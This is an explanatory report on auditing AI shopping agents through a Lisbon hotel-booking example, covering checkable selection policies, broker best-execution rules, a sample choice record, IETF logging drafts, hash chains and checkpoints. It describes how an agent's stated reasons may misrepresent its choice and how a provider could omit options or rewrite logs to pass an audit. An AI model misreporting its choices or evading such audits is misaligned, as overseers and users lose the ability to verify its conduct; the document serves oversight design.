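Even simple numerical rules can go wrong. Most programming languages store decimal numbers in binary by default, so 4.6 minus 4.3 comes out as 0.2999999999999998. A program that checks whether this is at least 0.3 would reject C and book A. Counting the ratings in tenths avoids the problem, since 46 minus 43 is exactly 3. The policy also has to specify whether the agent uses the displayed rating or the exact one, because a site may show 4.6 for a hotel whose average is 4.55 and 4.3 for one whose average is 4.34.

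If a provider replaced every judgement with a number, the agent would miss details that matter to the user. A guest rating averages many people's stays, so it may not reflect whether the rooms are quiet enough for someone who has to give a talk the next morning. A language model might learn that from the reviews.

One compromise is to let the model use its judgement within limits that a program can test. This seems a better use of a language model than asking it to calculate percentages. The provider could let it choose any eligible hotel that costs at most 3 per cent more than the cheapest, as long as it records a reason. In the Lisbon case, the policy would allow only A or C. An auditor might disagree with the reason but could still confirm that the model's discretion cost the user no more than €4.26 a night.

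### From written rules to an automaton

*AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents a tool that converts a company's privacy policy into rules that software can check while an agent runs. The tool covers personal data, but a provider that wants to check a selection policy faces much the same task.

AudAgent first has four language models read the privacy policy. Each model lists the types of data in the policy and, for each type, how the company collects it, what the company uses it for, who else receives it, and how long the company keeps it. AudAgent keeps an entry only if at least three of the models found it.

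Zheng and colleagues calculate how much confidence this voting adds. If $M$ models each judge an entry correctly with probability $\alpha$, and $m$ of them vote to include it, the probability that it belongs in the policy is:

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{2m-M}\right)^{-1}$$

If four models are each right 80 per cent of the time, an answer that three of them vote for has about a 94 per cent probability of being correct. The formula assumes that the models err independently, which Zheng and colleagues admit is an idealisation. Models trained on similar text may well misread the same ambiguous sentence, so the true figure is probably lower. When the four models read the privacy policy for Google's Gemini, Claude extracted 20 categories of data, but at least three models agreed on only 12 of these.

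AudAgent then builds an automaton for each type of data. An automaton is a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states, and only when an event meets a stated condition. Zheng and colleagues give an example based on the privacy policy of the agent platform AutoGPT. Under that policy, AutoGPT collects email addresses directly from users, uses them to provide its services, and may pass them to Google Workspace. The researchers add an assumed retention limit of 30 days.

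The automaton starts when an email address appears. It moves to a "collected" state if the user supplied the address directly, and to a "processed" state if the agent uses the address for the user's task. If the agent then sends the address to Google Workspace within 30 days, the automaton moves to a "disclosed" state. It accepts the agent's conduct if it ends in an accepting state, such as "processed" or "disclosed". If the agent sends the address to some other service, the automaton has no permitted move and AudAgent reports a violation. AudAgent also rejects any type of sensitive data that the policy doesn't cover.

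A similar automaton could check the conflict rule for hotels. After the agent selects a hotel that pays commission, its only permitted move would be to ask the user, and it could pay only after she confirmed. If the agent paid for C without asking, the automaton would have no transition for the payment.

The ranking rule needs a different kind of check. AudAgent compares each piece of data with the conditions for its own type, but C is the right choice only because of the prices and ratings of A and D. The checking program would have to apply the rule to the whole candidate set and compare the winner with the agent's booking.

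Neither kind of program can make a vague policy checkable. In its privacy policy, OpenAI says it considers "a number of factors" when deciding how long to keep data. Zheng and colleagues judged that sentence too vague to turn into a rule. A policy for choosing hotels based on "price, quality and other factors" would have the same problem.

The checker also depends on accurate information about what the agent did. In two tests of 100 texts each, AudAgent's detector found 75 per cent of the personal data in one set and 52 per cent in the other. If an agent broke the privacy policy with data that the detector missed, the automaton would not detect the violation. Prices and ratings usually arrive in labelled fields, so a hotel checker should be able to check those more reliably. Refund terms may be harder, because hotels often put them in a paragraph of text.

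### The duties of securities brokers

The closest existing duty is best execution, which binds securities brokers. A broker buying shares for a client can often choose among several exchanges, and the client rarely sees the prices she would have got elsewhere.

Article 27 of MiFID II, the main EU directive on investment firms, requires a firm to take "all sufficient steps" to get the best possible result for the client. The firm must consider price, costs, speed and the likelihood that the trade will go through, among other things. For retail clients, according to ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, the best result is judged by total consideration, which is the price plus the costs of the trade. FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokers, requires them in *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning* to use reasonable diligence to find the best market, so that the customer's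 price is as favourable as possible under prevailing conditions.

Both rules judge how the broker carried out the trade, so the price alone proves neither a breach nor compliance. An auditor should judge the Lisbon agent the same way. If the agent applied its policy correctly to the five hotels, it complied, even if a better hotel was missing from the search results.

The EU recently made its rules on brokers' written policies much more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) requires a firm to list the trading venues it uses, with the date it approved each one and the name and function of whoever approved it. If an order could go to more than one venue, the policy must state the criteria for choosing between them and how much each criterion matters. A firm that routes orders automatically must also describe its system and how it ensures that the system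 takes those criteria into account. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation on firms' order execution policies under MiFID II* (2026), the rules entered into force in August 2026 and will apply from 12 February 2028.

Under the regulation, when a client gives an instruction about one part of an order, the firm must still apply its policy to the rest. If the Lisbon user asked for the hotel closest to the conference centre, her request would replace the ranking rule, but the agent would still have to book a refundable room and ask her about any commission. According to Linklaters' *Commission adopts RTS on order execution policies*, ESMA has also clarified that a venue preselected by the firm does not count as the client's instruction if the client merely left it unchanged. By the same reasoning, a provider that switched on a "prefer partner hotels" setting could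 not call it the user's choice.

Brokers must also check whether their policies work. FINRA's *Best Execution* requires firms that don't review every order to review execution quality at least quarterly, for each security and type of order. If a firm finds that other markets give materially better results, it must change its routing or justify keeping it. The new EU regulation requires a review at least once a year. Firms must also decide in advance how far their prices may deviate from market reference prices, then test a representative sample of orders. A provider of hotel-booking agents could commit to a maximum error rate before it samples any bookings.

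Under Article 27(8) of MiFID II, a firm must be able to show clients, at their request, that it executed their orders in line with its policy. It must also be able to prove to the regulator that it complied with the whole article. A similar right would let the Lisbon user demand proof that the agent followed its policy when it booked her hotel.

EU law is stricter about brokers' conflicts of interest than the hotel policy is about commissions. It bans payment for order flow (PFOF), in which a third party pays a broker to send client orders to a particular venue. The ban began in March 2024 at EU level and on 1 July 2026 in Germany, which had used a temporary exemption, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin outlines key dos and don'ts for neobrokers after the PFOF ban* (2026). A&O Shearman's *PFOF is gone, the conflict of interest isn't* attributes the ban to legislators' view that such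 payments create a conflict of interest. Under a similar ban, the provider could not accept C's commission, so the agent would have nothing to confirm. The provider would also lose income that might have let it offer the agent for free.

### What happened to the EU's public reports

The EU also used to require brokers to publish evidence about their choices. Each firm had to publish a yearly list of its top five trading venues for every category of financial instrument and type of client, according to *Best execution*, a page by the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM). The venues had to publish reports on the quality of their trades.

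Legislators have since abolished both kinds of report. They suspended the venues' reports in 2021, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/790* (2024) removed the obligation. Their reason was that people rarely read the reports and could not use them to make meaningful comparisons. The same directive ended the brokers' yearly reports (DLA Piper, 2024). The Commission's 2026 regulation repeals the technical standards for both.

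The EU had prescribed the content and format of the brokers' reports, but this was not enough to make them useful. A client who read that her broker sent most of its orders to one exchange still could not tell whether her own trade had gone well. A yearly list of the five marketplaces where an agent made the most bookings would have the same weakness.

The legislators kept the written policy, the firm's own monitoring and the client's right to proof. They also expect a consolidated tape, a continuous feed of prices and trades from across the EU, to give brokers better data for that proof. For AI agents, this experience favours detailed evidence about individual choices over public summaries. Public reports might still help researchers compare many providers, but only if the researchers had a reliable benchmark.

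### Where hotels differ from shares

Hotels have no equivalent benchmark. A company's shares are the same on every exchange, so a broker can compare prices directly. Hotels A and D differ in things like location, noise and breakfast, and the user may care about something that neither the price nor the rating captures. Hotels also have no single feed of prices like the consolidated tape for shares, and a room at €142 may be gone an hour later.

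Comparisons can be hard for brokers too. According to Quadrant Regulatory's *FINRA Regulatory Notice 26-15 Best Execution Guidance*, FINRA is asking the industry whether it needs guidance on cases where one venue shows a better price but charges a higher access fee. A hotel with a low advertised price and a compulsory cleaning fee raises a similar problem, which a policy can solve by defining price as the total the guest must pay.

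Brokers also deal in products that have no single market price, such as a contract made to order for one client. Under the Commission's regulation, a firm that trades such a product with a client from its own account must first look for a reliable market price, then for the price of similar products. It may use its own pricing model only if it can find neither. A provider could adapt this approach by comparing the chosen hotel's price with the prices of hotels that have a similar rating and location on the same dates. This could reveal that an agent regularly pays more than comparable hotels charge, though it would not establish which hotel was best.

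The analogy with shares works much better once the agent has chosen a hotel. Several booking sites may sell the same room at C, for the same nights and with the same refund terms. The agent is then comparing identical products, so the policy can require the lowest total price. A provider could therefore accept a strict best-execution duty for where its agent buys and use a looser rule for which hotel it picks.

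### How a policy can fail

A company can be fined for having a vague policy. InnReg's *Broker-Dealer Fined for Inadequate Execution Quality Reviews and Supervisory Failures* (2024) describes a US broker whose written procedures did not explain how staff should review execution quality, which statistics to use or how to document the review. FINRA fined the firm, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. Before releasing a policy, a provider can test whether it is too vague by giving several people the same list of hotels and asking them to apply the rules separately. If they choose different hotels, the policy is too vague.

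Precise thresholds also have a drawback, because hotels can aim for them. If C's owner knew the policy and A's price, C could charge up to €146.26 and still be chosen. The provider could avoid this by giving users a plain summary and showing the exact thresholds only to auditors. The EU's new broker rules are similar in that, as Linklaters points out, they govern the firm's internal policy and add no new disclosures to clients.

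A provider can also change the weights after the fact. With a limit of 2 per cent instead of 3, the ceiling would be €144.84 and A would win. If the agent booked C under the 2 per cent version, it broke the policy, but the provider could make the booking look correct by showing an auditor the 3 per cent version. The version number and the time it took effect would reveal the mismatch, as long as the provider could not alter them later.

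Some changes are suspicious even when the provider makes them openly and in advance. For example, the provider might raise the limit from 2 to 3 per cent because its partner hotels tend to cost slightly more than their rivals. An auditor can test for this by applying both versions of the policy to the same past candidate sets and counting how many extra bookings go to hotels that pay commission. A large increase would not prove a bad motive, but the policy's owner should have to explain it.

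Finally, the model may never receive the policy. A compliance team might approve the rules for the Lisbon agent while the engineers give the model a shorter instruction to find a good, affordable hotel. The agent would often pick the right hotel anyway, because the cheapest eligible hotel is frequently good and affordable. A handful of correct bookings would therefore not reveal the problem. An auditor has to compare the approved policy with the instructions or code that were running at the time. The five hotels also make a useful test case, since an agent following the policy should propose C and ask for confirmation.

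The most reliable remedy is to put the eligibility and ranking rules in ordinary code and have the model supply only the facts those rules need. The model can still get those facts wrong. If it reads "free cancellation until 1 November" on 5 November and marks the hotel as refundable, the code will follow the rules correctly but still accept a hotel that should have been excluded.

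## What to record at each choice

A choice record is the log entry that lets someone else reconstruct one selection. It holds the data that was available to the eligibility and ranking rules at the time. When those rules run as ordinary code, an auditor can rerun them on this data and check whether they select the same hotel.

The choice record below is for the Lisbon booking and is written in JSON, a plain-text format that most software can read. In this version of events, the user accepted Hotel C and its commission. The dates, identifiers and €29 commission are fictional.

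```json
{
  "choice_id": "lisbon-0412",
  "instruction": {
    "text": "Book a hotel in Lisbon for the nights of 12 and 13 November, near the conference centre, at most €180 a night, with free cancellation",
    "limits": {"check_in": "2026-11-12", "check_out": "2026-11-14",
               "max_eur": 180, "max_km": 1, "refundable": true}
  },
  "policy": "hotel-selection v7",
  "model": {"requested": "model-x", "used": "model-x-2026-08-20"},
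  "tool": {"name": "search_hotels", "version": "3.2",
           "also_offered": ["find_stays 1.8"]},
  "query": {"time": "2026-10-05T09:14:08Z", "city": "Lisbon",
            "check_in": "2026-11-12", "check_out": "2026-11-14",
            "max_eur": 180, "max_km": 1},
  "candidates": [
    {"pos": 1, "hotel": "C", "eur": 145, "rating": 46, "km": 0.7,
     "refund_until": "2026-11-10", "result": "selected: upgrade"},
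    {"pos": 2, "hotel": "D", "eur": 151, "rating": 47, "km": 0.5,
     "refund_until": "2026-11-09", "result": "rejected: above 146.26"},
    {"pos": 3, "hotel": "A", "eur": 142, "rating": 43, "km": 0.8,
     "refund_until": "2026-11-11", "result": "rejected: upgrade found"},
    {"pos": 4, "hotel": "E", "eur": 140, "rating": 38, "km": 0.4,
     "refund_until": "2026-11-10", "result": "excluded: rating"},
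    {"pos": 5, "hotel": "B", "eur": 138, "rating": 41, "km": 0.9,
     "refund_until": null, "result": "excluded: refund"}
  ],
  "selected": "C",
  "conflicts": {"deals_list": "2026-10-05",
                "found": [{"hotel": "C", "commission_eur": 29}]},
  "permission": {"shown": "Hotel C, €290 in total. We earn a commission.",
                 "answer": "yes", "time": "2026-10-05T09:16:40Z",
                 "grant": "g-118"},
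  "action": {"tool": "pay", "payee": "Hotel C", "eur": 290,
             "check_in": "2026-11-12", "check_out": "2026-11-14"},
  "outcome": {"status": "confirmed", "booking": "HC-7712",
              "charged_eur": 290},
  "agent_statement": {"text": "Hotel C has better reviews for almost the same price.",
                      "written": "after selection"}
}
```

Ratings are in tenths, so 46 means 4.6. The candidates' prices are what the guest pays per night, including taxes and fees.

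### The request and the search

The record includes the user's words and the limits the agent derived from them. With only the limits, an auditor could check whether the agent obeyed them, but not whether they matched the request. If the agent had read "€180 a night" as €180 for the whole stay, it might have booked a much worse hotel and still looked compliant.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe a user who asks for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel. To ask for a refund, she needs to know which of the three agents made the mistake. A record of her original words and the query her agent sent would show whether the mistake began with her own agent.

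Without the policy version, the auditor would not know which rules to apply. The agent would choose a different hotel from the same five under a 2 per cent limit than under a 3 per cent limit.

The model field has two entries, the model the provider requested and the model that ran, because the two may differ. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog for logging coding agents, also lists them separately. If a model update causes an agent to misread refund terms, the provider needs the second entry to find the affected bookings.

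The tool field lists the search tool the agent used and another it could have used. Without the second entry, an auditor could not tell whether the agent preferred this marketplace or had no other to search.

The query helps show why a hotel is missing from the results. Suppose Hotel A had not appeared. If the agent had asked only for hotels rated 4.5 or higher, that filter would explain Hotel A's absence. If the agent had sent the query in the record, the marketplace would have either left Hotel A out or had no room to sell there.

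### The candidate set

Without the candidate set, nobody can tell whether the user could have had a better hotel. The provider has to save the set when the agent makes the choice, because prices and availability change and a later search would return different hotels. The saved set also has to include the hotels that were later filtered out. If the record contained only hotels A, C and D, an auditor could not see that a faulty filter had removed a good hotel.

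The record includes each hotel's position in the list because a model may favour options near the top. A single booking shows little about this, but an auditor could use the positions from thousands of bookings to check whether the agent tends to pick whatever the marketplace puts first. If the tool found 200 hotels and returned only five, the record should also include the total of 200.

The record lists the rule that eliminated each losing hotel. An auditor could work out most of these entries from the prices and ratings, so they are most useful when her result differs from the agent's. For example, the record might list a hotel as excluded for its refund terms even though its listing promises a full refund. In that case the code worked correctly, but the model misread the listing. To show this, the provider must also keep the text the model read, which the short example omits.

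The selected hotel has its own field because the agent might choose one hotel and book another. For instance, if a room sells out before checkout, the agent may switch to a different hotel without running the policy again.

The conflicts field covers all five hotels. If the provider recorded commissions only for the hotels its agent booked, an auditor could count how often the agent chose a hotel that pays commission, but could not compare that figure with how often such hotels were available. The field also gives the date of the provider's list of deals, because a blank entry without a date might mean that nobody had checked.

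### Permission, payment and outcome

The permission field includes the text on the approval screen, because a "yes" alone would not show whether the agent told the user about the commission. It also includes the ID number of a grant, a permission that a separate system issued and logged.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how agents can use such grants. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Under the draft, a confirmation in the agent's own interface is not enough to authorise an action, and the agent must tie it to a grant from an authorisation server. In the Lisbon booking, grant g-118 should name the payee, the amount and the dates, so that it covers only this purchase.

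The action field contains the exact arguments the agent sent to the payment tool. If the log recorded only "payment approved", an auditor could not distinguish a €290 payment to Hotel C from a €390 payment to someone else.

The outcome shows whether the user got what she approved. This is hardest to establish when a payment times out, because the hotel may have accepted the booking even though the agent received no reply. An agent that tries again could book two rooms.

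The provider should write the record in at least two steps, one before the payment and one after it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another IETF draft, now requires an entry before a high-risk system moves money. This rule was added because, under the first version, a log written entirely after the event could meet every requirement without proving that any check had come first. A hotel agent is not high-risk, but the same reasoning applies to it. An entry that names C before the payment is better evidence than one written afterward, when the provider knows which choice it has to justify.

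### The agent's stated reason

The last field contains the agent's explanation of its choice, labeled as the agent's own statement. The model that chose the hotel may also have written the explanation, and a fluent explanation can be wrong about why the model chose that hotel. Controlled tests are a better way to check whether such explanations are true.

A signed explanation can still be false. Kainan and Hershman point out that a valid signature shows who produced a record, but not whether its claims are true.

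FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends that agents in important systems write out their reasoning before they call a tool. This at least prevents the agent from fitting its explanation to the result of the call. But FINOS warns that some model companies hide part of their models' reasoning, so the log may be incomplete.

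The explanation is still worth keeping because it is evidence of what the provider's product told the user, and an auditor can compare it with the rest of the record. If the agent had said that C was the cheapest refundable hotel, the candidate set would show that this was false, because A cost €3 less a night. If the policy lets the model use its judgement within limits, the explanation may also be the only account of why the model preferred C to A.

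The provider should store the agent's explanation separately from the results of the ranking code. Calling the field `agent_statement` makes its source clear, whereas `reason` could easily mislead a reader who does not know which program filled it in. An auditor should not accept a compliance claim based on this field alone.

### What current specifications ask for

Most current specifications focus on what an agent did and whether it had permission. They require little or no information about the options it rejected.

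An IETF working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues in 2026 and replaced it with a new draft known as AIMS. Adoption means that the group has agreed to develop the text, which still has no legal force. The earlier draft has seven minimum items for an audit log:

- the agent's identity
- the user or system it acts for
- the tool or resource
- the requested action and the authorisation decision
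- the time and an identifier that links related events
- any risk assessment that affected the decision
- any later withdrawal of permission, and its cause

A log of the Lisbon payment could meet this list by stating that the agent, acting for this user, asked the payment tool to pay and that the server allowed it. The log could still omit the payee and the amount. Zhao and colleagues found the same gap in AIMS, whose minimum fields omit arguments such as an email's recipient. They note that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, does ask for them.

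A company could follow the AIMS minimum list exactly and still be unable to show whom its agent paid. The omission is understandable in a document about authorisation, and AIMS leaves each organisation to decide what compliance means.

*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record tied to the exact bytes of the request the server authorised. If the agent changed the payee after approval, the request would no longer match the record. The proposal is an individual draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF without the IETF's endorsement.

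Sharif's text is also an individual draft but is much closer to a complete log format. Each record has 12 mandatory fields, and the record of a tool call must include a hash of the call's arguments, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the arguments change. The draft bans raw inputs and outputs from the log, so any readable copy has to go into a separate system.

The worked example in Sharif's draft shows the effect of this ban. An agent transfers £500, and the log records the amount as a cost estimate but has no readable payee. It also records that the agent considered two alternatives, but not what they were, and even this count is optional. A similar log for the Lisbon booking could show an auditor that the agent considered four other hotels, but not which ones.

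If the marketplace or the provider had kept a copy of the search results, the auditor could still use the hash to confirm that the agent had received the same list. But without a copy, the auditor could not recover the price of Hotel A from the hash.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a broader system in which users, agents and outside services each produce records. Their sample record of an action shows that an agent created a calendar event, but not what the event was. They describe the field names as placeholders, so a later version could add such details. Their work is also an individual draft. The IETF declined a request for a preliminary session on the subject in July 2026, according to the history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). A revised draft followed in September.

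FINOS is the clearest in asking firms to record rejected options. In its voluntary guidance, it tells firms to document why an agent selected a tool and "why alternatives were rejected", and recommends doing the same for other decisions when possible. These instructions apply mainly to the two most detailed of its four logging levels.

In the 2026 Singapore Consensus's companion report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) advise developers to log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including "rejected plans". A rejected plan could be to search a second marketplace, so the phrase does not clearly cover each hotel an agent rejects, although the search results might count as outputs. The Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, but it is expert advice with no legal force.

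Kainan and Hershman's format has no field for rejected options, but it may capture more than either set of guidance. It records the arguments and results of each tool call, so a log of the Lisbon search would contain all five hotels. An auditor would still have to extract them from a long transcript, and a company proposed the format for software development rather than shopping.

ISO/IEC 24970 also covers logging by AI systems, as does prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Sharif claims that Agent Audit Trail supports both, but the Agent Audit Trail draft gives ISO/IEC 24970 the title of a different standard, on the life cycle of AI systems. It also still gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duties, although the EU has postponed them. A provider should check the standards themselves before relying on Sharif's claim.

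| Specification | Status | Arguments of the action | Rejected options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasselman and colleagues, now AIMS | IETF working group draft | Not in the minimum fields | Not in the minimum fields |
| Sharif | Individual IETF draft | As a hash | Optional count |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Individual IETF draft | Not in the sample record | Not in the sample record |
| Kainan and Hershman | Company proposal for coding agents | Yes | Only within tool results |
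| FINOS | Voluntary guidance for finance | Yes, with reasons | Yes, mainly at the two most detailed levels |
| Bengio and colleagues | Expert report | Yes | "Rejected plans" |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | International standards project | No specific requirement identified | No specific requirement identified |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft European standard | No specific requirement identified | No specific requirement identified |

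A provider that wants its agent's choices to be checkable will therefore have to add its own fields. Sharif's format allows this, since software that follows it preserves unknown fields in the details of an action. Because of the ban on raw data, the provider would still have to keep the list of hotels elsewhere and link to it.

### A receipt for the user

A complete record is too long for most users to read, but the provider can produce a short receipt from it. The receipt for the Lisbon booking might read:

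> Hotel C costs €290 in total for 12 to 14 November, with free cancellation until 10 November. We earn €29 from this booking. We found five hotels, and three met our rating and refund rules. The cheapest of those three was Hotel A, at €284. Guests rate it 4.3, compared with 4.6 for Hotel C.

The user can see from this how much more she paid than she would have at the cheapest eligible hotel. If she thinks Hotel A would have suited her better, she can complain or change her instructions next time. The provider could also let her download the full record so that a consumer group or a rival agent could check it for her.

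Bengio and colleagues want developers to build interfaces where users can inspect what an agent did for them. They cite OpenAI's proposal for a ledger of actions, which would let users check an agent's work without approving each step. Their discussion of auditability cites no shopping agent that offers such a ledger. Like the records in Warner's draft law, a ledger limited to actions could omit the hotels the agent rejected.

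The user's receipt can leave out the exact ranking thresholds and any commission rates that the provider has agreed to keep confidential, which can go to an auditor alone. But if the receipt omits the commission entirely, the user won't know there is anything to ask about.

### Personal data in the record

The record of one hotel booking shows when someone will be away from home and roughly how much she can spend. A year of records could reveal much more, such as regular visits to a hospital or a place of worship. Bengio and colleagues, citing Google, note that logs can become targets for attackers because they contain users' inputs and details of tool calls.

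The GDPR requires the provider to limit the personal data it holds, so the provider could divide the Lisbon record into two files. The first would hold the user's identity, her original words and the payment details, and the second would hold the limits, the policy version and the five hotels. An auditor could rerun the ranking rules with the second file alone, and fewer people would need access to the first.

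Splitting the record reduces the harm from a leak, but it does not make the data anonymous. The second file could still be personal data while the provider can link it to the user, and even without the link, an unusual trip might identify her.

The user's original words are the hardest part of the record to minimise. A user might ask for a hotel near the clinic where her mother is having treatment. If the provider keeps only a distance limit, it protects the family's privacy, but nobody can then check whether the agent understood the request. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full request until the time for complaints has passed and then keep only the limits.

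Hashing the data gives less protection than Sharif's draft suggests when it says that nobody can reverse a hash of a record's content. An attacker can guess the content and compare hashes. Suppose a hotel query consists of one of 10,000 cities, 365 arrival dates, 14 lengths of stay and 100 price limits. A powerful graphics card can hash all of the roughly 5 billion possible queries in seconds. The attacker would also need to know the exact format of the data, but a published standard would specify much of it.

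A provider can prevent such guessing by adding a long random value to the data before hashing it. The provider stores the random value separately and gives it to an auditor when needed. If the provider later deletes both the original data and the random value, the hash reveals practically nothing.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want a shared identifier to link the records of the agent, the marketplace and the hotel, but they warn that companies could also use it to follow a user from one service to another. They suggest a different identifier for each service, or encryption that only a chosen auditor can undo. Either method makes it harder for the companies to combine their records without the user's knowledge.

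If a user asks for deletion, Sharif's format replaces the record with a marker that shows when and why the provider deleted the content. An auditor can then tell a deleted booking record from a booking that the provider never logged. The auditor still can't check the choice itself, so a user with a complaint should download the record before asking the provider to delete it.

### Storage and retention

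The hotel list should take little space to store. The JSON example is about 2 kilobytes. A real search might return 50 hotels with 2 kilobytes of text each, for a total of 100 kilobytes. A million such searches would need about 100 gigabytes before compression. Sharif estimates that compression shrinks logs of this type to between a tenth and a fifth of their size, which would leave 10 to 20 gigabytes.

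The full text of those 50 listings would exceed Sharif's recommended maximum of 64 kilobytes per record. The provider could store the text in a separate file and put its hash in the choice record.

Agents that use ordinary websites through a browser are harder to log because they may receive a page of photographs and advertisements instead of a neat list from a tool. The provider then has to keep the page or a screenshot, which takes more space and might show the user's name or card details. An automatic filter could remove these personal details before storage, but it should keep the prices.

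Recording the agent's reasoning can cost more than recording the hotels it chose from. FINOS warns that its two most detailed levels of logging significantly increase costs, partly because the model has to generate extra text. Its second-lowest level captures flows of data and prompts so that a firm can reproduce what happened. If those data include the search results, this cheaper level would be enough to check a policy that runs in code. A provider with a limited budget should save the list of candidate hotels before it pays for longer explanations.

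The retention period should depend on the date of the stay as well as the date of booking. Sharif recommends keeping records for at least six months after the session ends for systems that are not high-risk. That period, like the AI Act's six-month minimum, could end before the guest arrives. The provider could instead keep the record until checkout and for a fixed period afterward, long enough for a complaint or a card dispute, and pause deletion if a dispute begins.

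FINOS also has a level with almost no retention, for low-stakes uses where a data leak is a greater danger than a missing audit trail. This might suit an agent that orders printer paper, but a provider that steers millions of small purchases can make a lot of money even if no single user loses much. Providers could keep full records for a random sample of small purchases and shorter records for the rest. An auditor could then look for a pattern of steering, although most of these users would have no full record of their own purchase.

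## Keeping the record complete and unaltered

An auditor can rerun the selection policy on the hotels in a choice record, but her result is unreliable if someone changed a price after the booking or if the log omitted a hotel. Cryptography is good at detecting later changes, but it cannot reveal an event that was never recorded. The auditor therefore also needs an independent record of the same events, written by a party that neither the agent nor its provider controls.

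### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

A hash chain links the entries in a log so that a change to one entry affects every later hash. The logging program computes each hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is entry number $i$, $h_i$ is its hash, $H$ is the hash function, and $\parallel$ joins two pieces of data. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, $h_0$. Sharif's log format uses SHA-256, a standard hash function with a 256-bit output. Nobody has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

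A toy function shows how this works. Suppose each entry is a single number. To get its hash, multiply the previous hash by 37, add the entry and keep the last three digits, starting from 100. A three-entry log of the Lisbon booking would look like this:

| Entry | Content | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hotels found | 37 × 100 + 5 = 3,705 | 705 |
| 2 | €145 a night | 37 × 705 + 145 = 26,230 | 230 |
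| 3 | €290 paid | 37 × 230 + 290 = 8,800 | 800 |

If someone changes entry 2 to €142 without changing the hashes, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 227 instead of 230. If someone deletes entry 2, the hash of the payment should be 375, but the log has 800. The log fails the check in both cases.

The provider can get around this because it knows the hash function. It could change entry 2 to €142 and recompute the last two hashes as 227 and 689, and the new chain would pass. It could also delete the last entry, the payment, because the first two entries form a valid chain on their own.

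A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. If the provider signs each hash, an intruder at the company that stores the log cannot rewrite the chain unnoticed, but the provider still can because it has the key. Signatures are optional in Sharif's format.

The provider can close this gap by sending another party a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries. If a consumer group received "3 entries, hash 800" on the day of the booking, neither the rewritten chain nor the shortened one would match. A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when the provider sent it. If the provider sends a checkpoint each evening, it could still rewrite a morning booking until then.

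The holder of the checkpoints could also be careless or dishonest. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a transparency log, a service that adds signed records to a permanent list and returns a receipt for each. Its design should prevent it from showing different histories to different auditors. In case one service is compromised, they suggest registering each record with several. The service needs only a hash of the record, though even a hash reveals that an interaction took place at that time.

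| What happened | Hash chain | Provider's signature | Checkpoint held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder edits an old entry | Detects it, unless the intruder recomputes the chain | Detects it | Detects it, if made before the edit |
| The provider edits an entry and recomputes the chain | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it, if made before the edit |
| The provider cuts off the latest entries | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it, if it covers those entries |
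| The provider writes a false entry from the start | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The provider never writes the entry | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

### The sixth hotel

Suppose the search tool returned a sixth hotel, F, at €130 a night. Hotel F has a rating of 4.2, offers refunds, pays no commission and meets all the user's limits, but the provider's log contains only hotels A to E.

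F is now the cheapest eligible hotel, so the price ceiling for an upgrade falls to €133.90. C, at €145, is too expensive to qualify, and no other hotel qualifies either, so the policy selects F. By booking C, the agent broke the policy and cost the user an extra €30 over two nights, while the provider earned its €29 commission.

The log passes the auditor's checks. When she reruns the policy on the five recorded hotels, she gets C. The user confirmed C and its commission, and the payment matches. The hash chain and the signature are valid. A checkpoint from that morning also matches, because the provider sent the hash of the same incomplete log. In the toy chain, an accurate log would have started with six hotels and ended with the hash 169, but the auditor has no accurate log to compare this one with.

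The user's receipt also wrongly lists hotel A, at €284 for the stay, as the cheapest that met the rating and refund rules, when hotel F would have cost €260.

The provider may have hidden F on purpose, or its logging program might save only the first five results to keep entries short. It is also possible that the marketplace never sent F, in which case the agent followed the policy correctly. The provider's log is identical in all three cases.

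### Why the provider's log is not enough

Zhao and colleagues prove that no log written only by the audited party can support a claim of full compliance. In their model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its log but never records an action it did not take. Independent writers, such as an email gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records.

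The proof compares possible histories. Let $R(w)$ be the records an auditor reads if history $w$ took place. Suppose the agent complied fully in $w_1$ and broke the policy once in $w_2$, but both histories leave the same records, so $R(w_1) = R(w_2)$. A rule that relies on the records has to give the same verdict for both. Accepting the claim that the agent complied fully would be wrong in $w_2$, and rejecting it would be wrong in $w_1$, so a rule that never makes mistakes must leave the claim undecided.

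An auditor who has only the provider's log cannot tell whether the provider left out a forbidden action. If one agent complied, and another did the same things plus one forbidden action that the provider omitted, their logs would be identical. Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints of the submitted entries would also be identical, so they can't reveal the omission.

Hotel F is a slightly different case, since the log includes the booking and omits only one of the options. But the same argument applies, because the provider's log would be identical whether the tool had returned five hotels or six.

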